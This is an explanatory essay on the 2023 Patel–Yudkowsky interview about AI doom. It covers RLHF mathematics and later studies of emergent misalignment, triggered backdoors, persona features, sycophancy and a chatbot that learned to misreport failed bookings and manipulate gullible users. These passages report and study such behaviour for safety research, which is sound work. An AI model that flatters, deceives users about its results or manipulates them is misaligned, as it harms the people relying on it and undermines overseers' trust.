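# Dwarkesh Patel's April 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether AI will kill us

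## What was this interview, and what does a listener need to know first?

On 6 April 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had warned since the early 2000s about the dangers of machines smarter than people. Yudkowsky thought such machines would probably kill everyone. Patel doubted it, and he spent most of the recording giving his reasons while Yudkowsky tried to rebut them. The episode runs for 4 hours 3 minutes, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky — Why AI will kill us* (2023). The podcast was then called The Lunar Society and is now called the Dwarkesh Podcast.

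Over four hours, Patel and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely doom was (the speakers' shorthand for AI killing or disempowering all of humanity). Patel never claimed that AI was safe. He said he was not convinced that doom was more than 50% likely (2:35:00). Yudkowsky said, "I think we are all going to die" (0:06:18), but refused to give dates or exact probabilities (1:45:03). When Patel asked whether training on human text at least improved the odds, Yudkowsky allowed that it might make a good outcome ten times likelier, but still called the result 0% (0:16:06). Even if Patel was right, the risk could still be frightening. Several times he asked only why a hopeful scenario didn't raise Yudkowsky's estimate of a good outcome to even 1% (2:49:06, 2:56:56).

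### The speakers and the week of the recording

Patel was a young interviewer who liked long technical conversations. Shortly before this interview, he had published one with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Yudkowsky cites the Sutskever interview with approval, not realizing it was Patel's until Patel tells him (0:53:25).

Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist, lead researcher at the small non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and widely regarded as a founder of his field. He had worked in it since 2001. He attended neither high school nor college (2:07:51), and much of his influence came through his writing. He wrote a very popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and a long series of essays on reasoning known as the Sequences, which he tells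 Patel were an attempt to produce people who could replace him (2:04:13). In the same months he also gave long interviews to Lex Fridman and to the cryptocurrency show Bankless, whose *Full Transcript* records the second of these.

Patel and Yudkowsky recorded the interview on 30 March 2023, a week before it was published. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, sixteen days before the recording. In February Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, produced threats against some users and a declaration of love to a *New York Times* columnist. Both speakers treat these events as fresh news. GPT-5 had not yet been released, and they use "GPT-5" and "GPT-6" to mean the next large steps up in ability. Neither had inside knowledge of those models.

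An open letter had called on AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and the day before the recording he published an article in TIME arguing that the letter asked for far too little.

His case there is short, and the interview takes most of it for granted. He wrote that what matters is what happens once AI passes human intelligence, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the dangerous thresholds lie. By default, he argued, the result would be a system that does not do what people want and does not care about them. He said an AI that cares is possible in principle, but nobody knows how to build one, and humans in conflict with a much smarter opponent would lose completely. Engineers usually solve problems by failing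 and trying again, but he argued that they cannot do that when the first serious failure kills them. He thought solving the problem could reasonably take thirty years or more. Most of the interview is an argument over the claim about caring, though Patel also challenges the claim that people get only one try, by suggesting that weaker AI systems will give them time to practise.

Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, to be lowered as methods improve, and a register of all sales of graphics processors, the chips used for training. He added that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He denied this in a note of 31 March, reproduced with the TIME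 text, and explained that he meant states should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. He also wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

Patel and Yudkowsky discuss the proposed halt for the first nine minutes of the interview and return to it after 1:30:17. Patel worries that calling for a stop now, over systems that nobody considers dangerous, will sound like crying wolf and use up public attention that may be needed for GPT-6 (0:02:54, 0:03:20). Yudkowsky replies that waiting may make a stop harder, because by then companies will have put the weaker models into everything and training methods will have improved (0:03:32). He says the time during a halt should be used to make people smarter until they can solve the problem themselves (0:06:18).

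### How a chatbot is made

Almost every argument in the interview depends on what happens when a company trains a language model. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. Many billions of numbers inside the program determine those probabilities. When training starts, the numbers are random, so the probabilities are too.

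The first stage of training, *pretraining*, repeats one exercise on an enormous number of passages that people wrote. If a passage contains the words "the capital of France is Paris", the training program gives the model everything up to "is", and the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The lower the probability it gives "Paris", the larger the error. The *loss function* measures this error, which training tries to reduce. A procedure called *gradient descent* then works out which small change to each of the model's billions of numbers would have made the error smaller, and makes those changes.

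The model can handle geography, grammar or chess because some arrangement of numbers that helped with prediction also gave it those abilities, not because anyone wrote in rules for them. Yudkowsky was describing these numbers when he wrote in TIME of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". The engineers understand the training procedure well but understand little about the numbers it produces.

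A model fresh from pretraining will continue a recipe, a quarrel or a racist pamphlet with equal fluency. It may respond to a question with more questions, because the internet contains lists of questions too. To turn such a model into an assistant, companies in 2023 relied on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and a second model learns from these choices to predict what people will like. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where pretraining left it. ChatGPT's helpful, slightly bland manner comes from this kind of training.

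Pretraining scores how closely a model's predicted text matches real text, and RLHF scores its outputs by predicted human approval. Both stages score outputs, so if a system has something like aims, neither stage measures them directly. Most of the disagreement between Patel and Yudkowsky is about whether good outputs are a reliable sign of good aims.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. The hard part is doing this when the system is more capable than they are. A chatbot that declines to help with a burglary is aligned in a modest sense, and Yudkowsky agrees that the systems of the day were not dangerous (0:03:13). He worries about a later system that can see how its makers test it and has options they never thought of. GPT-4's good behaviour is evidence about that system only if such behaviour carries over as ability grows. Patel tends to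 think it will, at least roughly, but Yudkowsky expects it to break down predictably "as you try to make the system smarter" (0:17:15).

Both men use a picture that was then circulating among AI researchers. It shows a shoggoth, a shapeless monster with too many eyes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a small smiley-face mask. The *mask* is the character that a language model presents to its user, and the *shoggoth* is whatever produces that character. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction by pointing out that the actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer is not Buffy (0:11:44). Later, when Patel suggests that a model trained on so much human writing might be sympathetic to human motives, Yudkowsky replies that a sympathetic mask is far easier to get than a sympathetic shoggoth (3:03:07).

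The drawing of a monster behind a mask implies that a language model contains a single creature whose nature differs from that of the character it plays. That may be true, but there may also be little behind the character except machinery for producing characters, with no agenda of its own. The drawing isn't evidence for either view, and nobody in March 2023 could settle the question by looking inside GPT-4.

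The word "orthogonality" is likely to confuse listeners, because Patel uses it differently from the literature on AI risk. There, the *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any goal can possibly go together with almost any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Patel opens the second topic under the heading of "orthogonality" (0:09:06) and soon claims that humans have not become "orthogonal" to the evolutionary process that made them (0:24:31), meaning that people still want roughly what evolution favoured. More than two hours in, Yudkowsky points out that they have been discussing a separate question, which is what motives a training process produces (2:13:06). Patel then accepts the thesis, saying that all sorts of goals are possible but that wildly alien ones seem less likely to him, given how people train these systems (2:14:30). The dispute is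 therefore about probabilities throughout, and Patel never argues that smart machines will automatically be good.

### How the talk is built

The interview covers its main topics twice. The first pass starts with the halt, then turns to whether human text or selective breeding could produce friendly minds, and then to human evolution as a precedent (from 0:24:31). Language models follow at 0:37:35. Patel asks whether AI systems could help to solve alignment at 1:07:15, and asks for predictions at 1:44:42. From 1:56:55 the two talk more personally about Yudkowsky's life, and they clear up orthogonality only after that.

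At 2:35:00, Patel says he will now give the main reasons he doesn't think doom is likely, some prepared beforehand and some that occurred to him during the conversation. He numbers the first four and adds two more as they come up. Most had already appeared in some form, and the table shows where.

| Patel's reason for doubting doom | Raised at | Earlier version at |
|---|---|---|
| The whole frame around alignment and AI may be wrong | 2:35:00 | 1:21:22 |
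| Alignment may be easier than people think | 2:42:43 | 0:16:44 |
| AI may stay near human level for a while, which would allow checks on it | 2:51:11 | 0:41:17 |
| Treating all possible AI drives as equally likely may be a mistake | 3:02:15 | 2:29:08 |
| Animals bred to be both smarter and friendlier might stay friendly | 3:19:09 | 0:09:06 |
| The theory predicts nothing short of doom | 3:27:12 | 1:45:46 |

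In the episode notes, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel tells listeners who want the crux to skip to 2:35:00 through 3:43:54, which is 69 minutes, or a little over a quarter of the interview. This is decent advice for someone with an hour to spare, but they will miss the longest exchange on evolution and the argument over whether people could check an alignment plan that an AI system had written for them. Both come earlier, and the recommended part relies on them without repeating them properly. The final twenty minutes, on writing fiction and on whether rational people succeed in life, have little bearing on the rest.

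The interview is also a spoken conversation, so sentences break off and examples fail halfway. When Patel asks to restart a muddled sentence, Yudkowsky won't let him (2:55:02). The transcript introduces errors too, such as "RLHS" for RLHF (0:33:10). Either man's exact words therefore deserve less weight than those of a published paper.

Patel says that if any single item on his list is true, doom "doesn't make sense or is much less likely" (2:35:00). That overstates the importance of two of the six items. Four describe ways things could go well: the problem is easy, there is time to work on it, the drives turn out tolerable, or friendliness survives the growth of intelligence. The other two do not describe a way for humanity to survive. The complaint that the theory predicts nothing before the end is a reason to trust Yudkowsky less, but he could have a poor record as a forecaster and still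 be right about this. The suspicion that the frame is wrong doesn't rule out doom either, because a better frame might lead to an equally gloomy conclusion.

Those four are not independent of each other either. Patel argues that alignment might be easy because current models learn from human thought (2:42:43). He suggests that AI might linger near human level because progress could slow down when models learn from human text (2:52:52). He also argues that an AI system's drives need not be alien, because it has taken in "all of our output" (3:02:45). Three of the six reasons therefore rely heavily on the fact that language models learn from human writing, and all three get weaker if that learning does less than Patel supposes.

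## Does learning from human text give a model human-like motives?

Patel's hope starts from the claim that an AI has to simulate people's thoughts and emotions to predict their writing, because people write what they do as a result of what they think and feel (0:11:36). He expects this to give the system something like human psychology before anyone has tried to make it nice (0:11:13).

Prediction plausibly requires some simulation. A model that continues a quarrel between two brothers will predict better if it tracks what each wants and resents. But a novelist can track a murderer's wishes without sharing them. Patel's argument needs a further step, from representing human motives to having them, and most of the conversation from 0:11 to 0:24 is about that step.

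### The actress and the child

Yudkowsky uses the example of the actress who plays Buffy to reject the inference from learning human text to having human-like motives (0:11:44). Patel prefers the analogy of a child, and argues that a child told to be nice is more likely to become nice than to keep up an act for twenty years (0:12:05). Yudkowsky replies that this depends on what you tell the child to be, and that the fair comparison for a language model is a child who has to play an alien (0:12:22).

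Yudkowsky then gives his own upbringing as an example. His parents raised him as an Orthodox Jew, and he learned to give the right answers because wrong ones brought punishment, but he didn't adopt the religion. He took his ethos instead from the science fiction in his parents' library. Patel objects that most children keep their parents' religion, guessing that fewer than half leave. Yudkowsky answers that religions are selected for keeping their members, and that a religion brought by aliens would lose many more (0:14:12).

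Both stories are about a learner who already has a nature. The young Yudkowsky liked the novels and found the religion alien because of tastes he already had. A language model starts as random numbers, so it has no earlier tastes that could conflict with human writing. If it ends up unlike the people it imitates, something about the training task must be the cause. Patel doesn't make this argument, though it is probably the best reply to the Orthodox story. Yudkowsky could answer that predicting everybody is a very alien problem that no human ever has to solve (0:16:06).

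### Is it simpler to be a character than to play one?

Patel's more technical argument comes at 0:14:19, and Yudkowsky calls it cope before he answers it. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Among solutions that do equally well, training tends to find a simple one.
2. A system that pretends to be a character is more complicated than one that just is the character, because it needs a pretender as well.
3. Training asks the system to be some particular character.
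4. So training will tend to produce a system that really is that character.

Patel assumes, without saying so, that training rewards the model for being one particular character. This is false of pretraining, which teaches the model to "switch masks to anyone on the Internet", as Yudkowsky says (0:14:42). A random person would do badly at guessing the next word of every recipe, legal brief and forum post, so a preference for simple solutions can't favour a single sincere person here.

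After pretraining, companies train the model toward one character, a helpful assistant. Patel's argument is stronger when applied to this stage, and at 0:33:17 he more or less applies it that way, saying it is simpler for the model to become what RLHF rewards.

Yudkowsky then challenges the appeal to simplicity itself (0:33:30). Engineers often penalize large parameter values in a model, which discourages needlessly complex solutions. He says natural selection pushes towards simplicity much more strongly, because very little information can enter the genome in each generation. Yet, on his account, humans still ended up wanting things other than the spread of their genes.

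This is a good answer to the claim that simplicity guarantees sincerity, but a weaker one to Patel, who only needs simplicity to make sincerity more likely. How simple a motive is to learn depends on the concepts the learner already has. Apes had no concept of a gene, so they could hardly have evolved a wish to spread their genes, and a taste for ripe fruit was much simpler. After pretraining, a model already has some representation of a kind and honest person, because it has had to predict what such people write. The same pressure toward simplicity that gave apes a crude substitute might therefore give a language model roughly the character its trainers intended.

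*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a better version of Patel's argument than he did. The paper, by three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, points out that a pretrained model can already portray all sorts of agents pursuing goals, and that assistant training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a human-like character could plausibly take part. It argues that deep learning probably tends to adapt machinery the model already has, much as evolution turned one ancestral forelimb into many different limbs. The paper presents this as a conceptual reason to expect reuse.

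Reuse doesn't quite establish Patel's conclusion that the model is sincere, though. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can portray Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its makers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies. It could also answer every question about those Olympics as Bob, who honestly doesn't know. The system would then mislead its user although no character in it is lying. A switch between two honest characters, which might be very simple, would therefore be enough to produce the pretence that Patel assumes needs an extra pretender.

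### How clever must a predictor be?

Yudkowsky's case for an alien behind the mask starts with the abilities an AI would need to predict him very accurately (0:17:15). He reflects on his own thinking and finds it inadequate, and he models other people and sometimes tries to persuade them, so the AI must be capable of that kind of thinking. He adds that when an actor plays somebody unlike himself, the character comes out less intelligent than the actor, so an alien mind that played him accurately would have to be somewhat smarter than he is. He grants that this is "not airtight logic".

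Yudkowsky published a tighter version of this argument, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), two days after the interview came out. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He argues that the difficulty of this task doesn't stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of that text, because a scientist reporting a measurement only has to read the dial, while a predictor has to work out what the dial would show. He concludes that the task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

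A reply on the Alignment Forum, also titled *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, accepts that prediction doesn't stop at human level but calls parts of the reasoning after that "confused or wrong". The reasoning certainly has a gap. Perfect prediction would take superhuman ability, but no model predicts perfectly, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways. Over a wide range of ability short of perfection, copying how people think may well be the most efficient way to predict them.

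The argument is also about ability, whereas Patel asked about motives. To reach a conclusion about motives, Yudkowsky needs "a new coherence born within the system" (0:17:15), and he says only that he suspects this will happen. His chess example shows the difficulty. He correctly points out that a system able to predict every player in a database is nothing like an average player (0:21:41). But such a system will also predict a weak player's blunders, so it has no wish to win at chess either, and it may not wish for anything.

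Yudkowsky guesses that the model would want some distorted version of accurate prediction (0:22:08). He argues that even the undistorted goal would leave no room for people (0:22:30), because the text they produce is hard to predict. A model that wanted predictable text, and had enough power, would do better to fill the world with one endlessly repeated letter. Patel suggests that it might keep humans to supply data (0:23:19). Yudkowsky replies that it would not need to predict humans if there were none left.

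Yudkowsky's argument in that exchange holds if the system has a preference about the state of the world, but pretraining gives no obvious reason why it should. Engineers choose the passages in advance, so the model can score better only by improving its guesses, never by making the text easier to predict. A drive to rearrange the world would have to appear later, as a side effect of greater intelligence. Yudkowsky expects something like that, and says training wouldn't install the exact goal of prediction. His universe of predictable text therefore illustrates how a harmless-sounding goal could exclude humans, but it is much less well supported as a forecast.

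### From the average of humanity to a 10% chance

Patel's guess about what lies behind the mask gets more modest as the interview goes on. At 0:20:55 he suggests that the shoggoth might become the average of all human psychology and motives, though he calls this just one possibility. Yudkowsky objects that a system that predicts everyone is not an average of them. Patel explains that he meant an average of motives, in a system that can still simulate anybody (0:21:56). This idea is coherent, and the chess example doesn't refute it, but Yudkowsky says it seems "0% probable" to him (0:22:08).

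Yudkowsky still makes this objection, now with a better illustration. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies his later book with Nate Soares, describes an excellent actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a bar, which she could presumably do without being drunk herself.

By 3:02:45 Patel has stopped arguing about the average and says only that the system might be very sympathetic to human motives. (The transcript reads "not conceivable", but the context requires "not inconceivable".) He puts the chance at 10% or more, though he admits he doesn't know the probability (3:03:14). Yudkowsky asks him to name a goal that human flourishing would satisfy best. Patel suggests an AI that keeps people in a zoo, then retracts the word "zoo".

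Patel's answer was poor, but the demand was rather unfair. Hardly anyone could write down a good friend's goal as a quantity to maximise, yet good friends exist. Still, Patel had given no reason for choosing 10% rather than 1% or 40%, and he had no experiment to support the figure.

### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In February 2025, researchers came across relevant evidence by accident while fine-tuning models, which means giving a finished model further training on a smaller set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they trained GPT-4o and an open model from the Qwen family on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. Then they asked neutral, open-ended questions. The altered GPT-4o gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. The altered model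 recommended that AI enslave humanity, named Hitler as an inspiring figure, and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

The control experiments matter more than the lurid answers. Training on secure code in reply to the same requests had no such effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, even though the assistant's replies were identical. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about whoever wrote it, not just on the code being insecure. The Decoder also reports a version in which models learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. Those models behaved badly only when the trigger was present.

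This result partly supports Patel. A person who secretly puts a security hole in your code is more likely to wish you harm in other ways, and the model's behavior changed as though its traits were linked the way they are in people. But 6,000 examples were enough to turn a friendly assistant malicious, and with a trigger the same network could be either. That is harder for Patel to explain, because it resembles an actress playing two roles.

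*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports a repeat of the GPT-4o experiment and proposes a more mundane explanation, that fine-tuning broke the restraints added to a text predictor. On this account, the model went back to its default behaviour rather than taking on a malicious character.

### Characters inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity inside a model into many separate patterns, or features, some of which match a recognisable idea. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples and picked out the features whose activity had risen. In ordinary text, one of these features responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening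 this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on bad advice about health, law or car repair had the same effect as training on bad code. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the training on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It had a few narrow faults beforehand but wasn't generally malicious, and training it on bad advice made it about as malicious as the ordinary version became. If the malice came only from missing restraints, this version should have been generally malicious from the start. The test isn't perfect, because this version had still been trained as a helpful assistant.

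When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. So a model can change internally while its outputs still look good, which makes good outputs weaker evidence of good aims. The feature that became more active resembles a familiar kind of fictional villain, though, rather than the alien creature in the shoggoth drawing.

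In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to 17% to 35% misaligned answers, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. In one model, strengthening a single feature led to 62% misaligned answers, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. To find where the villainous persona came from, they searched a million web documents for text that activated the responsible features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

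So far this fits Patel's idea that human writing supplies the psychology. But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on those human-written documents, misalignment didn't reliably appear. It did when they used questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material. They suspect that the answer format or the machine-written phrasing makes the difference. A model can therefore learn a lot about villains from human text without becoming one, and presumably the same is true of good characters. Human text seems to supply the range of characters, and later training strongly influences which one appears. The earlier stage still has some effect on the outcome. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could partly predict its alignment scores on particular questions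 afterwards.

Researchers can also locate traits more directly, with *persona vectors*. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they start from a plain description of a trait, average the model's internal activity over examples that show it, and subtract the average over examples that don't. The result is a direction inside the model, and adding or removing activity along it strengthens or weakens the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, this works for "evil" and for flattery, and activity shifts along the same directions whether a prompt or further training causes the change. They also describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in models that have had only pretraining, where it picks out helpful, professional human types.

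These results support Patel's view of where the assistant's character comes from. Its manner did not have to be created from scratch in training. But the results don't show that anything in the machine has the assistant's motives in the sense his argument requires, because a well-prepared actress would also have detailed internal representations of her part.

### Is anything behind the character?

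Marks and colleagues draw this work together in the persona selection model, which holds that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a vast range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes an incident in which Claude told staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an opening thought about concealing its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of runaway machines in stories about AI.

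They then ask whether anything besides the characters has aims. The language model itself might be a shoggoth, playing the Assistant for purposes of its own. At the other extreme, it might be like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. They also describe a "router", which falls between the two. For example, a model that a company trains to keep users engaged might learn a crude mechanism that keeps switching to whichever character holds the user's attention. It would then pursue a goal that none of its characters has.

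Marks and colleagues give mixed evidence on this point. Outside the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly goes back to continuing documents. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. That counts against a shoggoth with steady purposes, which should show up in any format. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a task it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one example it gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The same model before assistant training was usually close to even. A pure predictor would give the two sides roughly equal odds, so the Assistant's preferences had affected its predictions of the user's text. Marks and colleagues think such observations don't settle much.

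If Marks and colleagues are right about the characters, Yudkowsky was too confident in 2023 that a model's motives would be a distorted version of the goal of predicting text. Patel's conclusion still wouldn't follow, because human-like motives include bad ones, and even an ordinary grudge would be dangerous in a much more capable system. Marks and colleagues themselves expect dangerous conduct to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

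Yudkowsky was also talking about smarter systems than the ones these researchers have studied. Networks that start from random numbers can learn superhuman chess or Go purely from reward, without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore think that far more training after pretraining could allow a model to have goals that don't belong to any character. Companies increased that training substantially in 2025. Marks and colleagues' impression, which they don't claim to have measured, is that the Assistant's character was still as useful for predicting behaviour as before.

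## Does training on human approval make a model nice or only make it look nice?

After pretraining, a model can play almost any character, so much depends on the later training that rewards one of them. Yudkowsky asked Patel whether he really thought a model had nothing to gain by manipulating people into giving a thumbs up (0:33:10). Patel replied that the easiest way for a model to earn the reward is to "just become the thing RLHF wants you to be" (0:33:17), though he qualified this with "at least for now".

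Patel then compares RLHF to a tribe that kills anyone who shows a desire for power before learning to hide it, and lets the friendly members breed (0:34:53). Yudkowsky replies that this works better when the creatures you breed are stupider than you and stay in the environment where you bred them (0:35:12). Neither explains how RLHF uses approval to change a model, but the mathematics is short and settles part of the argument.

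### From comparisons to a score

RLHF relies on comparisons because people are bad at giving consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues noticed this in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and had raters pick the best of four texts instead.

The network that learns from these choices, the *reward model*, gives every answer a number r. The usual assumption ties these numbers to the raters' choices like this:

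P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one. A one-point gap raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a two-point gap raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Raters who choose at random only shrink the gaps between rewards. A taste that most raters share does more damage because the reward model learns it too. Choosing an answer for its compliments raises its reward in the same way as choosing it for its accuracy.

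Finally, the engineers train the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the model can start producing strange text of a kind that was absent from the human judgments used to train the reward model, so the reward model's scores for it mean little.

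If p(y) is the starting probability of an answer y, the best possible new model gives y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, call this distribution q. The quantity above can be rewritten as a constant minus β × KL(new model, q). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the quantity is highest when the new model matches q exactly. Real training only approximates this.

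Suppose a user asks for an opinion of his bad business plan. The starting model gives an honest answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The reward model gives honesty 1 point and flattery 2. At β = 1, the honest answer's weight is 0.8 × e, about 2.17, and the flattering one's is 0.2 × e², about 1.48. Flattery therefore rises to 1.48 out of 3.65, or about 40%. A lower β makes movement cheaper:

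| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 55 | 93% |

A one-point gap means that 73% of raters preferred the flattery, so at β = 0.25 the model flatters more often than its raters wanted. Stronger optimization (a lower β) can do the same with a smaller bias. If only 55% of raters preferred flattery, the model would still flatter about 93% of the time at β = 0.05.

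The formula partly supports Patel. It includes the starting probability p(y), so RLHF only reweights answers that the model could already give. But no term in the formula represents a motive. A network that liked the user and one that only wanted high scores would score equally well if they gave the same answers, so Patel's appeal to simplicity needs evidence beyond the fact that RLHF works.

Engineers can get a similar shift without changing the language model by generating several answers and showing the user only the one with the highest reward. In the example, a set of ten answers includes at least one flattering answer 89% of the time, and a flattering answer always gets the highest reward. The user therefore sees flattery 89% of the time, even though the language model's motives, if it has any, haven't changed. So a shift toward pleasing answers is poor evidence about motives in either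 direction.

### Flattery outside the example

Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which means endorsing what the user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines when training on human approval makes it worse. The analysis starts with the answers that the model already gives, before this training, to users with a false belief. Sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the highly rewarded ones. Under light training, the model drifts toward agreement if agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting the user. Under heavy training, a few answers with extreme rewards can dominate, so a model could become more sycophantic even though corrections scored better on average, and a company that checked only the averages would miss the problem.

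The same analysis shows that a model is nearly immune to this effect if it almost always gives one answer before training, because training then has little to amplify. If the honest answer in the example starts at 99.9% instead of 80%, β = 0.25 leaves flattery at about 5% instead of 93%. Patel could take some comfort from this, since a more capable model should be surer of its facts, but the earlier studies that Shapira and colleagues cite found that sycophancy tends to grow with model size.

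Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. They also derive a remedy, a penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above its starting level and otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. Patel expects this sort of progress, in which somebody finds a fault, works out the cause and removes it. But the remedy depends on knowing which bias to look for and being able to tell that the user's belief is false.

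*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews two results from real models. One team optimised Claude 2 harder against a model of human preferences and found that some forms of sycophancy increased, though not all, because raters also reward truth when they can recognise it. Another team found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Warmth is a large part of what most people mean by "nice", and in this study training for it could make models less honest.

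### A model that picks out the gullible

Yudkowsky spoke of manipulation, which is a more serious way to win approval than agreeing with people. A year and a half after the interview, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested almost exactly what he had described. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

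In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower if it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether New York was a good idea in this weather. In a therapy setting, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or be violent, and the chatbot learned to give it. Before training, the chatbot had behaved well almost everywhere. The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

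Most real users don't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them from hints about their character and still gave the other 98% proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the model. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. When the researchers used another model to filter out bad conversations, the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

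This favours Yudkowsky on the point he actually made at 0:33:10. The model could gain from manipulating users, and ordinary training taught it to do so. The study has obvious limits. The model was small, the researchers wrote the gullibility into the users' descriptions, and they call the feedback in one of the four settings unrealistic. But the design also favoured good behaviour in one way, since nobody asked the model to deceive anyone and it had already been trained not to.

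Whether the model meant to manipulate anyone is much less clear. Williams and colleagues let the trained models write out private reasoning and found some passages consistent with deliberate strategy. More often, the reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded, as if the model had persuaded itself that its behavior was good for the user. Patel's phrase is accurate, though not in the way he would like, because the model did become what the feedback rewarded. The problem was the feedback, since sincere flattery would have earned as many thumbs up as deliberate manipulation.

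### Did the method carry over from one GPT to the next?

Patel also argues from the record of RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model gives the feedback by following written principles. He says that if an alignment technique worked on GPT-2, it presumably worked on GPT-3 and so on (0:46:32). Yudkowsky says the methods didn't really work on the early models and then failed more visibly on the later ones (0:47:12). He begins to concede that the later failures were larger versions of the earlier ones, then corrects himself and says that new kinds appeared. He also questions whether anybody applied RLHF to GPT-2 at all (0:47:33).

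OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences three and a half years before the interview. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train a 774-million-parameter version of the model to continue stories in a chosen style. Raters preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The researchers included Paul Christiano, whose long disagreement with Yudkowsky comes up a few minutes earlier in the recording (0:44:40). So Patel was right that the same basic training method had lasted from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

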